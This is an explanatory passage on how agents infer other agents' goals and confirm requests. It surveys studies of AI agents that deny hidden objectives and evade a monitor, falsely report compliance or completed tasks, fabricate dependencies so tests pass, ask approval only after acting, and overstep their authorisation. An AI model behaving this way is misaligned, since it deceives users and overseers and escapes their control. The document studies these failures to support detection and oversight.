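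A model can also state in its reasoning that it is departing from the task and still mislead a reader who doesn't know what the task was. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave models source texts and asked for output faithful to them. On sources the study classed as "opposing", the Claude model justified a departure in 65.1% of its reasoning texts, for instance by arguing that the source was misinformation. Such reasoning looks responsible, and a reader without the original instruction can't tell that the model has replaced the task. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure without mentioning that it was departing from the document. The hotel's agent, which has never seen Ana's request, would struggle to notice either failure.

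In the same experiment, when a model's reasoning explicitly aimed at faithfulness, its output was almost always faithful, at least within a single reply. In a booking that takes many steps, an agent has more chances to lose a condition such as "refundable" between stating its intention and paying.

### Training models to disclose a hidden objective

Training might make a model disclose information it would otherwise withhold. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer and, when the user asked whether the answer was true, said it was not. In the other half, it answered correctly and said so. None of the exchanges concerned objectives or secrets.

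The researchers then gave the model longer tasks with instructions to pursue a hidden objective and keep it confidential. In one task, a user wanted flights and a restaurant for visitors to a conference. The hidden instruction was to book only American Airlines, even though its flights were far more expensive. After the task, the researchers asked the model whether it had been pursuing a secret objective and, if so, what it was.

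Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. With the training, it admitted nearly every hidden objective, and it wrongly admitted one in at most 1% of runs that had none. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives found with the share of admissions that are correct, rose from 0 to 0.98 out of 1. When questioned further, it gave between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. In three of the four tasks, this held even when its instructions supplied an innocent cover story.

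This design detects concealment because the hidden objective was in the model's input. The untrained model acted on the objective but denied having it, while the trained model could report it. Two variations suggest that the training did more than teach the model set phrases. The effect largely disappeared when the model learned to admit only errors that the researchers had inserted into its responses. It also mostly disappeared on questions where the correct admission contradicted a false belief the model held. The training seems to have worked by linking the model's answers about itself to what it took to be true.

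After training, GPT-4.1 completed hidden objectives and evaded a monitoring program about as often as before. It also disclosed what its instructions told it to do whether or not it had succeeded, so its answer is evidence of the goal it was assigned, not of what it achieved. When a user's request conflicted with the operator's instructions, the model followed the operator 61% of the time, down from 72%. Since disclosing the secret also meant disobeying the operator, some of the gain in disclosure may be due to disobedience. Li and colleagues accept this but doubt that it is the main cause.

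The prompts in these tests stated the objectives, so the models could read them. A model may not be able to put into words an objective it acquired in training. *AuditBench* (2026) offers some encouragement, because it trained hidden behaviours into models and found that the models often disclosed them readily when asked. *AuditBench* considered this unrealistic for its purposes and trained the models further, on conversations edited to reveal nothing, so that they would resist disclosure. Anyone who trains a model can do the same, and a counterpart cannot tell from the model's denial whether they did.

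Training for other purposes can also affect whether models disclose their failures. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) followed models through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. It found that the tendency to admit failure was unstable, with some training runs ending in frequent admissions and others in few. The labelling method seems to produce few false alarms, since it wrongly labelled only 1.5% of 4,010 correct answers as admissions.

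It is still reasonable to ask a model about its objectives, because asking takes little effort and a model with the right training gives an informative answer. How informative the answer is depends on how common hidden objectives are. Suppose a model admits 97 out of 100 hidden objectives and falsely admits to one in 1 out of 100 cases where there is none. These rates are consistent with an F1 score of 0.98 on a set of cases where half involve a hidden objective. If 5% of agents have a hidden objective, about one admission in six is false, and fewer than two denials in a thousand are false. The untrained GPT-4.1 denied everything, so a denial from it would leave the probability of a hidden objective at 5%.

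### Reports after a broken rule

Nobody told the agents in the next two experiments to hide anything. *The Agent Knew* (2026) counted cases in which an agent took an action after reading the fact that made it a violation, which happened in 2–13% of episodes across four open-weight models. The study then checked whether the agent's report of its work was false. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) similarly sorted the final reports that agents wrote after breaking a rule in realistic office tasks. Both studies tested the same four models, or close versions of them.

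| Model | False reports in *The Agent Knew* | False reports of compliance in *Unfinished-Bench* |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 5% | 12 of 20 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7% | 9 of 20 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 71% | 12 of 19 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 46% | 0 of 10 |

Muse Glimmer did badly in both columns. The other models' results differ so much between the two that nobody should treat accurate reporting as a fixed property of a model. The samples in *Unfinished-Bench* are small, and the experiments selected violations differently, but such differences are part of the reason a score from one experiment may not hold in another setting. A counterpart that has read a good score for the model behind Ana's agent still doesn't know how accurately the agent reports on hotel bookings.

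Because the agents in *The Agent Knew* had read the relevant fact, missing information can't explain their false reports. The reports may still not amount to concealment, since a model can have a fact in its input and fail to apply it when writing a summary. More suspiciously, some agents asked for permission after they had already acted. Across 1,081 violations, 70% of the reports with such a late request were false, compared with 8% of the rest. Part of that gap arises because Muse Glimmer both asked late and misreported more often than the other models. Among reports from the same model on the same type of task, false ones were still 2.8 times as common after a late request. A confirmer who sees a request for approval should therefore check whether the agent has already acted.

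*Unfinished-Bench* also counted reports that were true but unhelpful. In 9 of 20 cases, the larger model gpt-oss-120b described what it had done without calling it a violation. Ana's agent would do the same if it wrote, "I booked the room at 120 euros for both nights." The statement would be true, but only someone who remembered the condition about refunds would see a problem. Other models did better. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never falsely claimed compliance in its 5 cases, and the six models with lower violation rates disclosed the violation in most of theirs.

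### Reports of completed actions

An agent can check whether it has finished a task, so a report that the task is done seems easier to get right than a report about motives. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) found agents that did not check. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea jointly ran the evaluation, which tested three models on 12 routine tasks, such as booking a flight in a web browser and entering it in a calendar.

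The agent clicked the button to pay. The browser tool returned a message that the agent should take a snapshot of the page to see what had changed. The agent waited instead, then wrote that it could see the message "Payment has been completed". The next snapshot still showed the payment form. The agent clicked something else, again took no snapshot, and wrote that it could see the reservation details. It then created two events in a real Google Calendar, with a reservation number, flight times and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was finished.

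This is hallucination in the sense defined earlier. It is also the simplest kind of lack of access, since the agent had not looked at the page it described. The calendar entries make the error harder to catch, because a user who doubted the agent's message and checked the calendar would see what looked like separate evidence of a booking, although it came from the same unsupported claim.

Two other cases from the evaluation went wrong differently. In one, an agent noted in its reasoning that it would be unable to attach an employee handbook to a welcome email, but two steps later it sent the email, which said that the handbook was attached. In the other, an agent handling a refund reasoned that it must not show the customer the company's internal risk flags. It then included them in its message, and afterwards reported that it had informed the customer "without revealing internal risk flags".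 The report described the agent's intention as if the agent had carried it out. Such errors may often arise this way, because the plan is already in the record as text and a summary can repeat it.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests for such errors. The researchers stopped agents just before a step where models tended to go wrong, saved the agent's full input, and asked models for the next action. In one case, an agent had to send two colleagues separate messages about their passwords. Its attempt to switch from the first colleague's chat to the second's had failed, and the page still showed the first colleague's name. The agent carried on as if the switch had worked and sent the second colleague's password to the first. Because the saved input shows whose chat was open, researchers can tell that the model disregarded evidence it had, which they couldn't tell from a false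 final report alone.

Agents also misreported their work in conditions closer to ordinary use. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own email accounts, file storage and a chat server. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks and tried to make them fail. In several cases, the agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system contradicted their reports.

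In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner emailed the agent a made-up password, asked it to keep the secret and later asked it to delete the email. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. With the researcher's approval, it wiped its local email setup instead and reported that the secret was gone. The owner then opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there. The agent had only removed its own access to the mail. Its report may have sounded convincing because it had done something drastic that was related to the goal.

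Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures occur and did not estimate how often. Most participants were looking for weaknesses, so counting their successes would not have given a useful rate. In one case, a second request helped: an agent asked to list all emails from a 12-hour window returned six, then returned all 18 when the same person asked it to cross-check. That person was an impostor seeking private data, but legitimate users can also get a better answer by asking the agent to check again, because that makes it consult the mailbox. If they only ask "Are you sure?", the agent may reply without checking.

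Some false reports of success come from tasks that give an agent no acceptable way to fail. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a student project at Uppsala University, Matter (2026) asked coding agents to set up software that needed a package they could not legitimately obtain. The agents usually wrote a fake replacement so that the tests passed, and the programs around them mostly recorded a success. Adding a rule against fake packages to one system's prompt reduced them from 16 of 16 runs to 15 of 24.

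The remedy that worked best combined a direct rule with a clear way to stop and report the problem. With this remedy, two models produced no fakes in 16 runs in a simple agent that Matter built. With so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as 17%. Applying the remedy to the existing systems took more work. Both needed a dedicated tool for reporting a problem, and one also needed a new prompt that put less emphasis on passing the tests. For Ana's agent, the equivalent would be an instruction not to substitute another kind of room, and a way to return "no refundable room under 200 euros" as a completed task.

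## Inferring a goal from messages and actions

The hotel's agent can infer what goal Ana's agent has from the prices it requests, the pages it opens and when it stops. This inference needs no cooperation from Ana's agent, so it can work even when that agent's self-report is inaccurate. But it depends on assumptions about how agents with different goals behave, and if those are wrong, the hotel's agent can be confident in a wrong conclusion.

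### Weighing goals with Bayes' rule

Suppose an unfamiliar agent asks the hotel for forty prices in one evening, covering every weekend until spring. It may be shopping for a traveller, or it may be collecting prices for a competitor (price scraping). The hotel's agent can weigh the two explanations with Bayes' rule:

1. It lists the goals the stranger might have, here scraping and a real booking.
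2. It gives each goal a *prior*, the probability before it looks at the behaviour. If one new agent in ten has turned out to be a scraper, the priors are 0.1 and 0.9.
3. It estimates the *likelihood* of the behaviour under each goal, meaning how probable the forty requests would be if the agent had that goal. Suppose 80% of scrapers ask for that many prices, but only 5% of buyers do.
4. It multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the total. The result is the *posterior*, the probability after the observation.

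For scraping, this gives

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.08 ÷ 0.125 = 0.64

Scraping is now the more likely explanation, but it is far from certain. Among 1,000 new agents, 80 of the 100 scrapers and 45 of the 900 buyers would send forty requests. A hotel that blocked all 125 of these agents would wrongly block 45 buyers.

The posterior depends heavily on the prior. At a hotel where only 2% of new agents are scrapers, the same forty requests give a posterior of about 0.25. Later behaviour can also change the estimate, and the old posterior serves as the new prior. Suppose the stranger makes its forty requests and then asks the hotel to hold one room, which buyers are ten times as likely as scrapers to do. The probability that it is a scraper then falls from 0.64 to about 0.15.

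A scraper could avoid detection by imitating a buyer. If it asks for prices exactly as buyers do, its behaviour is equally probable under both goals. With a likelihood of 0.05 for each, the posterior is 0.005 ÷ (0.005 + 0.045), or 0.1, which is the same as the prior. However long the hotel's agent watches this behaviour, it will learn nothing about the scraper's goal. Similarly, the message "I want to book a room" is no evidence of a real booking if scrapers are as likely to write it as buyers are.

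### How a goal predicts actions

The likelihoods in this example came from counting past visitors. For a new kind of behaviour there may be nothing to count, and the observer has to derive the likelihood from the goal itself. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, did this by assuming that agents plan more or less rationally. They calculated how useful each available action is for reaching a goal and made the more useful actions more probable:

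P(a | g) = exp(β·V_g(a)) ÷ Σ_b exp(β·V_g(b))

Here V_g(a) is the value of action a for goal g, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The *rationality parameter* β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always picks the best action.

Suppose an agent has to choose between a hotel's non-refundable room at 120 euros and its refundable room at 160. The cheaper room is worth 4 points more to the agent if its goal is a low price, and 4 points less if its goal is a refundable room. The hotel's agent considers both goals equally likely and then sees the first agent pick the cheaper room. The posterior probability of the low-price goal is 0.60 with β = 0.1, 0.88 with β = 0.5, and above 0.999 with β = 2. The same choice can therefore be weak or nearly conclusive evidence of the goal, depending on β, which the observer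 usually has to assume.

To test whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, and told them the dot was an alien heading for one of the goals. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. While the dot was on a path that led equally well to two goals, they divided their ratings between the two, and they became confident once it turned towards one. They also drew conclusions from routes the dot did not take. If a gap in the wall offered a short cut to one goal and the dot went round the wall instead, they rated that goal as less likely. Similarly, if an agent never opens the cancellation terms, the hotel may infer that it is less likely to want a booking it can cancel.

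Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with several models, which allowed for random noise, changes of goal and subgoals. For example, a woman who suddenly turns round in the street may be walking erratically, may have changed her mind, or may have just posted a letter on her way somewhere else. The model in which agents sometimes change their goal fitted the ratings best, and did better than a simple rule based only on the dot's latest step. The participants had an easier task than the hotel, though, because the experimenters had marked every possible goal in advance.

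### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inferring an agent's goal is harder without a short list of candidates. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means working out a *reward function*, a score for each situation or action, that would explain the agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterises all the reward functions under which a given behaviour is optimal. Some of them are useless for inferring a goal. For example, if every action earns zero, every behaviour is optimal.

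Researchers therefore need a reason to choose one reward function over another. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell preferred simple functions that are zero in most situations. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) instead combined prior knowledge with the evidence to get a probability for each possible reward function, much as the hotel's agent did with its two goals.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that the difficulty gets worse when the agent may be irrational. Even an observer who knows exactly what the agent does in every situation has to split this behaviour into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into actions and contains all the agent's skill and biases. For any reward function, some planner produces exactly the same behaviour.

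Suppose an agent always picks the cheapest room. Each of these explanations fits:

- It wants a low price and chooses well.
- It wants a high price and always makes the worst possible choice.
- It wants nothing and follows a fixed rule of picking the cheapest room.
- It gets a reward for doing whatever it in fact does.

More observation can't separate them, because they predict the same choice in every situation.

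Most people would accept only the explanation that the agent wants a low price and chooses well, perhaps because the others seem contrived. Occam's razor turns this intuition into a rule: prefer the explanation with the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that following this rule leads to the wrong explanation. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour alone. Very little extra code is needed to turn that description into "follows a fixed rule and wants nothing". A realistic account of a person's wishes and biases is longer because it contains more information. Adding just two minus signs turns the realistic account into its opposite, in which the person wants the reverse and plans perversely.

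The claim that any reward function fits the behaviour has a short and complete proof. The argument about simplicity is less strict, because the length of a description depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" language without being able to define one. They still argue persuasively that an observer needs assumptions that the behaviour doesn't supply, such as that agents usually try to get what they want. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, and they often agree on who is being irrational.

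### Predicting without knowing the goal

A hotel needs to know whether Ana's agent will pay, cancel or demand a refund. Modest assumptions may be enough to predict that, without a complete account of what the agent wants. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) supports this view. Their program learns a task by watching an expert and performs nearly as well by the expert's own standards, though it may never identify those standards.

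This relies on the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose the value of a booking to Ana is a weighted sum of its price, its refundability and its distance from her meeting. A program that learns from her past bookings doesn't have to find the weights, because if its bookings match hers on average in all three respects, they are worth as much to her on average. The guarantee fails if the list leaves out something she cares about, such as noise. The program could then match her on price, refundability and distance and still book rooms that are too noisy for her.

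New conditions are a more serious test. Suppose the hotel has watched an agent make twenty bookings, and the cheapest room was refundable each time. "Cheapest room" and "cheapest refundable room" fit all twenty bookings equally well, so the hotel has no new reason to favor one goal over the other. It could have predicted every booking correctly and still not know what the agent will do in the first week when the cheapest room is non-refundable. A single choice in such a week would help the hotel distinguish the two goals.

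An observer can face this problem even when it knows the goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) makes three generous assumptions: the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise, the agent always picks the action it believes to be best, and the agent is right about what its actions lead to in the setting where the observer has watched it. Only the agent's beliefs about the underlying causes are hidden.

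In their example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and tries to keep patients healthy. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. The observer knows these results:

| Result | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blood pressure, healthy | 20% | 40% |
| Normal blood pressure, ill | 20% | 0% |
| Abnormal blood pressure, healthy | 20% | 20% |
| Abnormal blood pressure, ill | 40% | 40% |

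The system now gets patients who also take a drug that keeps their blood pressure normal. Bellot and colleagues constructed two accounts of the underlying causes that both produce exactly the figures in the table. On one account, 80% of the new patients would be healthy with treatment B and 20% with A, so the system would choose B. On the other, 40% would be healthy with B and 80% with A, so it would choose A. The system's past behaviour does not show which account it believes.

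The observer can rule out A for the new patients only if two shares from the table add up to more than 1: those with normal blood pressure who were healthy under B, and those with normal blood pressure who were ill under A. Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Neither share can be larger than the share of patients with normal blood pressure, so the sum can exceed 1 only if more than half of the earlier patients had normal blood pressure. Past behaviour therefore supports a firm prediction only about conditions that were already common.

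In this example, the advantage that the system assigns to B could lie anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. Watching the agent in several different settings can narrow such a range. But if the observer knows that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, the observer can't narrow the range at all. The range widens if the system has learned to pursue a stand-in for health. If the stand-in registers at least 90% of healthy patients as healthy, the range is −0.64 to 0.82.

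These are the worst cases among all the sets of beliefs that fit the record. Most agents will behave less strangely, and an ordinary guess will often be right. So the modest assumptions are good enough for the hotel's routine business, but they don't guarantee anything about situations that were rare in its records, such as a night when the whole city is full.

### When the observer is a language model

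A hotel that deals with thousands of agents might well leave these judgements to a language model, which can read messages as well as count requests. Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Latent Intentions*, tested how well models infer hidden roles in a word game. Five of the six players get the same word, such as "banana", and the sixth, the spy, gets a related one, such as "apple". Nobody knows at first who the spy is, so even the spy has to work out its own role from the others' clues. In each round, every player describes its word in one sentence without lying, and then they all vote to eliminate someone. The spy wins if it is one of the last two players, or if the voting stays tied for three rounds.

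The researchers built three types of player and let each type play the spy against the others.

| Type of player | How it decides on clues and votes | Wins as spy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Responds to the conversation as it stands | 9.58% |
| Role-guessing | First estimates every player's role, including its own | 13.75% |
| Role-guessing with logic software | Also guesses the other side's word and checks clues with a theorem prover | 17.08% |

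The rates are averages over four models, including GPT-4o and Mistral-Medium, with thirty games for each model and pairing. Each of the three types of player therefore played 240 games, winning 23, 33 and 41 respectively. The logic software and role-guessing together probably helped, since a gap of 41 wins to 23 would be unlikely by chance. The eight extra wins from adding the software to role-guessing could easily be chance.

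The spies' low win rates also reflect how well the other players did. If everyone voted at random, the spy would survive to the last two in about one game in three. The models playing against the spy were therefore much better than chance at identifying it.

The game is simpler than the hotel's problem. It has only two roles, every player knows what both roles are, and nobody may lie. The models date from about 2024, so current ones may do better. Quan and colleagues also calculated a score for skill at inferring intentions, but it measures how closely a player's clues resemble the majority's word and the other players' clues. A player could score well by giving vague clues, without working out anyone's role.

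### Comparing behaviour with the model's internals

When an agent makes a poor move, its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it has a different goal, lacks skill or is mistaken about its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate these explanations by looking inside a model. They showed gpt-oss-20b a whole grid in text form and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to dense mazes. The share of the model's moves that were optimal fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest.

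The researchers then recorded the model's activations and trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to reconstruct the maze from them. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. Even on the largest grids, it placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, though it was worse at finding walls. The researchers used this reconstruction to estimate how the model represented the maze. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one.

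The model may have made these errors while pursuing the right goal with an imprecise map, but an observer who saw only its moves might have attributed them to a different goal or a lack of rationality. The 57.9% is probably an overestimate, because there are only four possible moves and a wrong one will sometimes suit the imprecise map by chance. The model's moves matched the real maze slightly better (87%) than the reconstruction (82.5%), which suggests that the probe missed some of the model's information about the maze. Changing the activations altered the model's moves only when the researchers changed all layers at once, so it is unclear whether the model uses the map in the form the probe reads.

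The information a probe can recover also depends on when the probe is applied. A second kind of probe could predict the next move 41.5% of the time before the model had written out its reasoning and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. But accuracy in recovering the map of the maze fell from 75% to 60%.

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) inferred the next step of a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, before it began that step. They gave the model tasks with two to four listed steps, such as checking whether a list contains a palindrome. They then copied the output of 122 attention heads, components that move information from one part of a text to another, into a separate run of the same model and had it describe the operation without seeing the original task. The description matched the coming step about 60% of the time when the output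 came from the end of the preceding line of code, and over 90% when it came from the indentation that followed. A language model judged the matches and gave credit for partial ones. When the researchers inserted the same output into a program in another language, the model usually wrote that step there too, so the signal affects what the model does.

Their explanation is that the model keeps rereading the task, compares it with what it has written so far and works out what remains, rather than carrying its goal forward from word to word. If booking agents work the same way, a summary that omits the word "refundable" removes that condition from every later step, because the model has nowhere else to find it. The company that runs Ana's agent could use a probe to look for such losses.

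### Requests that fit several goals

Agents have to infer goals from their own principals' messages too, because people rarely spell out everything they want. Suppose another traveller, Ben, tells his agent, "Get me a room in Lisbon for two nights." If half of the people who write this mainly want a low price, 30% want to be near the centre and 20% want a quiet street, an agent that always follows the most likely reading will be wrong half the time. Better reasoning won't help, because the message doesn't say which of these Ben wants.

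It can also be a mistake to act on the likeliest reading. Ben will probably travel as planned. The refundable room costs him 320 euros if he travels and nothing if he cancels, while the non-refundable one costs 240 euros either way. If q is the chance that he cancels, the refundable room costs less on average when

320 × (1 − q) < 240

which means when q is above one in four. For someone with a 30% chance of cancelling, an agent that simply assumes the trip will go ahead picks the wrong room. Asking Ben might be better still, though it interrupts him.

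The hotel's agent has even less information. Suppose 40 of every 100 guests want a refundable room, and in 4 of those cases the guest's agent leaves the condition out. The other 60 guests only want the lowest price. The hotel's agent then receives "Book the cheapest room" 64 times, and about 6% of these messages are missing a condition. Even if it knew this rate exactly, it couldn't tell that Ana's message is one of the 4.

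It is hard to count how often agents misread requests, because a misreading can look like disobedience. Some of the agents that overstepped their authorisation in Zhang and colleagues' tests may have thought the request permitted what they did, while others may have ignored a limit they had understood. An agent that posts private code to a forum does the same damage in both cases, but a clearer request would help with a misreading, whereas disregard for a limit calls for a control that blocks the post.

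Agents can also add a goal that nobody gave them. In some of their mazes, Arghal and colleagues placed a key that opened nothing. The task was only to reach the goal square, but gpt-oss-20b picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves went towards it. In another maze, two routes were equally short and one of them contained a key. The model collected it in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. These results show that familiar associations can distract an agent from a clear instruction, but they don't measure how agents handle vague ones.

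### Sources of error

Observers often go wrong by leaving the true goal off their list of possible goals. In the scraping example, the hotel's agent considered only scrapers and ordinary buyers. Suppose a tenth of new agents act for travellers with flexible dates and are as likely as scrapers to ask for forty prices. With priors of 0.1 for scraping, 0.1 for flexible buyers and 0.8 for ordinary ones, the posterior for scraping falls from 0.64 to 0.40. A real booking is now more likely than scraping, although the stranger's behaviour hasn't changed. Adding "some other goal" to the list would allow for goals the hotel's agent hasn't considered, but it would have to guess how likely forty requests are under a goal it can't describe.

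An observer can also consider the right goals but misjudge how the agent acts on them. The parameter β allows for random slips, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people deviate from rationality in systematic ways, and repeated errors mislead an observer who expects random ones. Suppose an agent wants a low price but always picks the first room listed, and the hotel lists its refundable rooms first. With β = 0.5 and the values used earlier, each choice of the more expensive, refundable room favours the refundable goal by about 7 to 1. After five such choices, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 in favour of a goal the agent doesn't have. The hotel could discover the agent's habit by changing the order of the list.

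Deliberate imitation is different, because the agent adapts to the observer. However, imitation often makes the agent's goal harder to achieve. A scraper that asks for only as many prices as an ordinary buyer collects very few, and it needs many separate identities to collect the rest. The hotel can't detect such a scraper from one visit, but it has made scraping slower and more expensive. This protection is much weaker against an agent that only has to misbehave once. If honest purchases are useful to it anyway, it can act like an honest buyer for months without losing anything, then misuse the credit it has earned.

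An observer with a sound list of goals and a sound model of the agent can still be overconfident if it counts the same evidence several times. Suppose each price request is 1.5 times as likely to come from a scraper as from a buyer. An observer that treats forty requests as independent raises 1.5 to the 40th power and gets a ratio of about 11 million to 1. But a single decision to check every weekend may have produced all forty requests. If the observer counts them as one event, as in the original example, the ratio is only 16 to 1 in favour of scraping (0.8 against 0.05).

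The hotel can check its estimates against what happens later. If its estimates are accurate, about 64% of the agents it gave a 64% chance of scraping should turn out to be scrapers. It can check this only for agents it lets in, because an agent it blocks can't book. To learn how many real buyers it turns away, the hotel has to let in some of the agents it suspects.

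## Asking for confirmation: when it pays and what a yes proves

A question helps only if it is about the point that has gone wrong and reaches someone who knows the answer. The hotel's agent couldn't tell Ana's message apart from the 60 in which the guest only wanted the lowest price, but it could have asked, "Is a non-refundable rate acceptable?" If Ana's agent still had her request in its record, it might have reread it before answering. If a summary had replaced the request, Ana's agent could only have guessed or asked Ana.

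### Forms of confirmation

People check each other's understanding all the time, mostly without noticing. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, divide each contribution to a conversation into a presentation, in which one person says something, and an acceptance, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. In one recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". On this account, Alan hadn't succeeded in asking his question when he first spoke it, because Barbara hadn't yet understood him.

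A listener may have missed an utterance, noticed it without catching the words, heard the words correctly but not understood them, or understood what the speaker meant. An email delivery receipt is evidence only that the message arrived. Speakers usually want evidence of understanding, but only enough to meet what Clark and Brennan call the *grounding criterion*, which is that both sides believe the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes.

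Agents can ask for this evidence in several forms. Suppose Ana's agent is about to book the non-refundable room and checks with her first.

| Form | What the agent writes to Ana | How the wrong booking can still slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit question | "Shall I book the room now?" | Ana says yes to the refundable room she has in mind |
| Read-back | "A refundable room in Lisbon, two nights, at most 200 euros a night. Correct?" | The agent repeats her words and then sends the hotel different ones |
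| Restatement | "I'll take the room at 120 euros, which you can't cancel. Is that right?" | The agent leaves out the cancellation terms |
| Clarifying question | "Might you need to cancel?" | The agent asks about breakfast instead |

A plain "yes" or "OK" resembles the "uh huh" people say to keep a conversation going. Clark and Brennan describe such sounds as a sign that the listener is passing up a chance to correct something, and a click on an "approve" button may show no more than that.

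Read-backs work well where the exact wording matters. Customers who called British directory enquiries repeated the number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, and operators split long numbers into groups short enough to remember. But a read-back between the two agents would not have helped in Lisbon. The hotel's agent could have repeated "cheapest room, these dates" word for word, but "refundable" was already missing when Ana's agent sent the message.

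A restatement is more revealing because it uses new words. In another of the recorded conversations, one speaker mentions "that young gentleman from the park" and the other asks whether he means Joe Wright. The name shows whom the listener has in mind, so the speaker can correct a mistake. The hotel's agent could have answered, "That is the room at 120 euros, with no refund." Ana's agent might then have compared "no refund" with her request.

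The reply to a restatement needs room for more than yes or no. One speaker in the recordings, unsure of a name, says "a man called Annegra?" and the listener answers "Yeah, Allegra", which confirms who is meant and corrects the name. A form with only yes and no buttons would not have captured the correction.

Clark and Brennan argue that people try to keep the combined effort of speaker and listener low. An agent can produce a page of restatement with almost no effort, but Ana has to read it. The parties may also differ in how sure they want to be that they have understood each other. A father teaching his five-year-old a game may keep testing the boy long after the boy thinks he has understood. Similarly, the hotel's agent may only need to establish which room to charge for, while Ana also cares what happens if she cancels.

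### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gives a rule for deciding whether to ask. Horvitz developed the rule with LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

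The rule needs a value for each combination of what the program does and what the user wants. These values are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | The user wants an appointment | The user doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut opens the calendar | 1.0 | 0 |
| LookOut asks | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| LookOut does nothing | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, acting is worth p on average, asking is worth 0.6 + 0.2p, and doing nothing is worth 0.8 − 0.5p. The program should therefore do nothing when p is below 0.29, ask when it is between 0.29 and 0.75, and act when it is above 0.75. It can use these two thresholds without calculating the averages each time, and LookOut let users set them directly.

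The thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, so the program should be surer before it opens one. Someone in a hurry loses more when help doesn't appear, so the program should act at a lower probability.

If the user didn't answer, LookOut waited for a while, then apologised and withdrew the question. That is sensible when doing nothing does little harm. An agent that takes silence as consent will wrongly assume approval whenever its principal is away from the screen.

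Sometimes a program can avoid asking by doing less. When LookOut couldn't work out which day an email meant, it showed the whole week and let the user choose. Ana's agent could similarly book the refundable room at 160 euros and tell her. She can still switch if she prefers the cheaper room.

### When a question is worth its cost

A single value for asking has to cover everything that may follow, including a wrong answer. To see how much depends on the confirmer, the parts need separate symbols:

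- p is the chance that the proposed goal is right.
- L is the loss if the agent acts on a wrong goal.
- c is the cost of asking.
- d is the confirmer's catch rate.
- f is the false-rejection rate, the share of right goals that the confirmer refuses.
- R is the cost of refusing a right goal.

An agent that acts without asking loses (1 − p)L on average. An agent that asks pays c every time. It still loses L when the goal is wrong and the confirmer lets it through, and it loses R when the confirmer refuses a right goal. On average, this comes to

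c + (1 − p)(1 − d)L + pfR

Asking pays if this is less than (1 − p)L, which simplifies to

(1 − p)dL > c + pfR

The left side is the loss the confirmer prevents, and the right side is the loss from asking plus the loss from needless refusals.

For the Lisbon booking, suppose p = 0.95, L = 400 euros, c = 2 euros' worth of attention, f = 0.05 and R = 20 euros, perhaps because the price goes up while the agent sorts out the refusal. With a catch rate of 0.9, asking prevents 0.05 × 0.9 × 400 = 18 euros of loss on average and costs 2 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 20 = 2.95 euros, so the agent should ask. With a catch rate of 0.1, asking prevents only 2 euros of loss, which is less than the 2.95 euros it costs, so the agent should go ahead without asking.

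The calculation assumes that catching a mistake avoids the whole loss. That may be too generous, since the last refundable room could sell while Ana is thinking. If catching it saves only 60% of the loss, the benefit falls from 18 euros to 10.80, which is still well above the cost.

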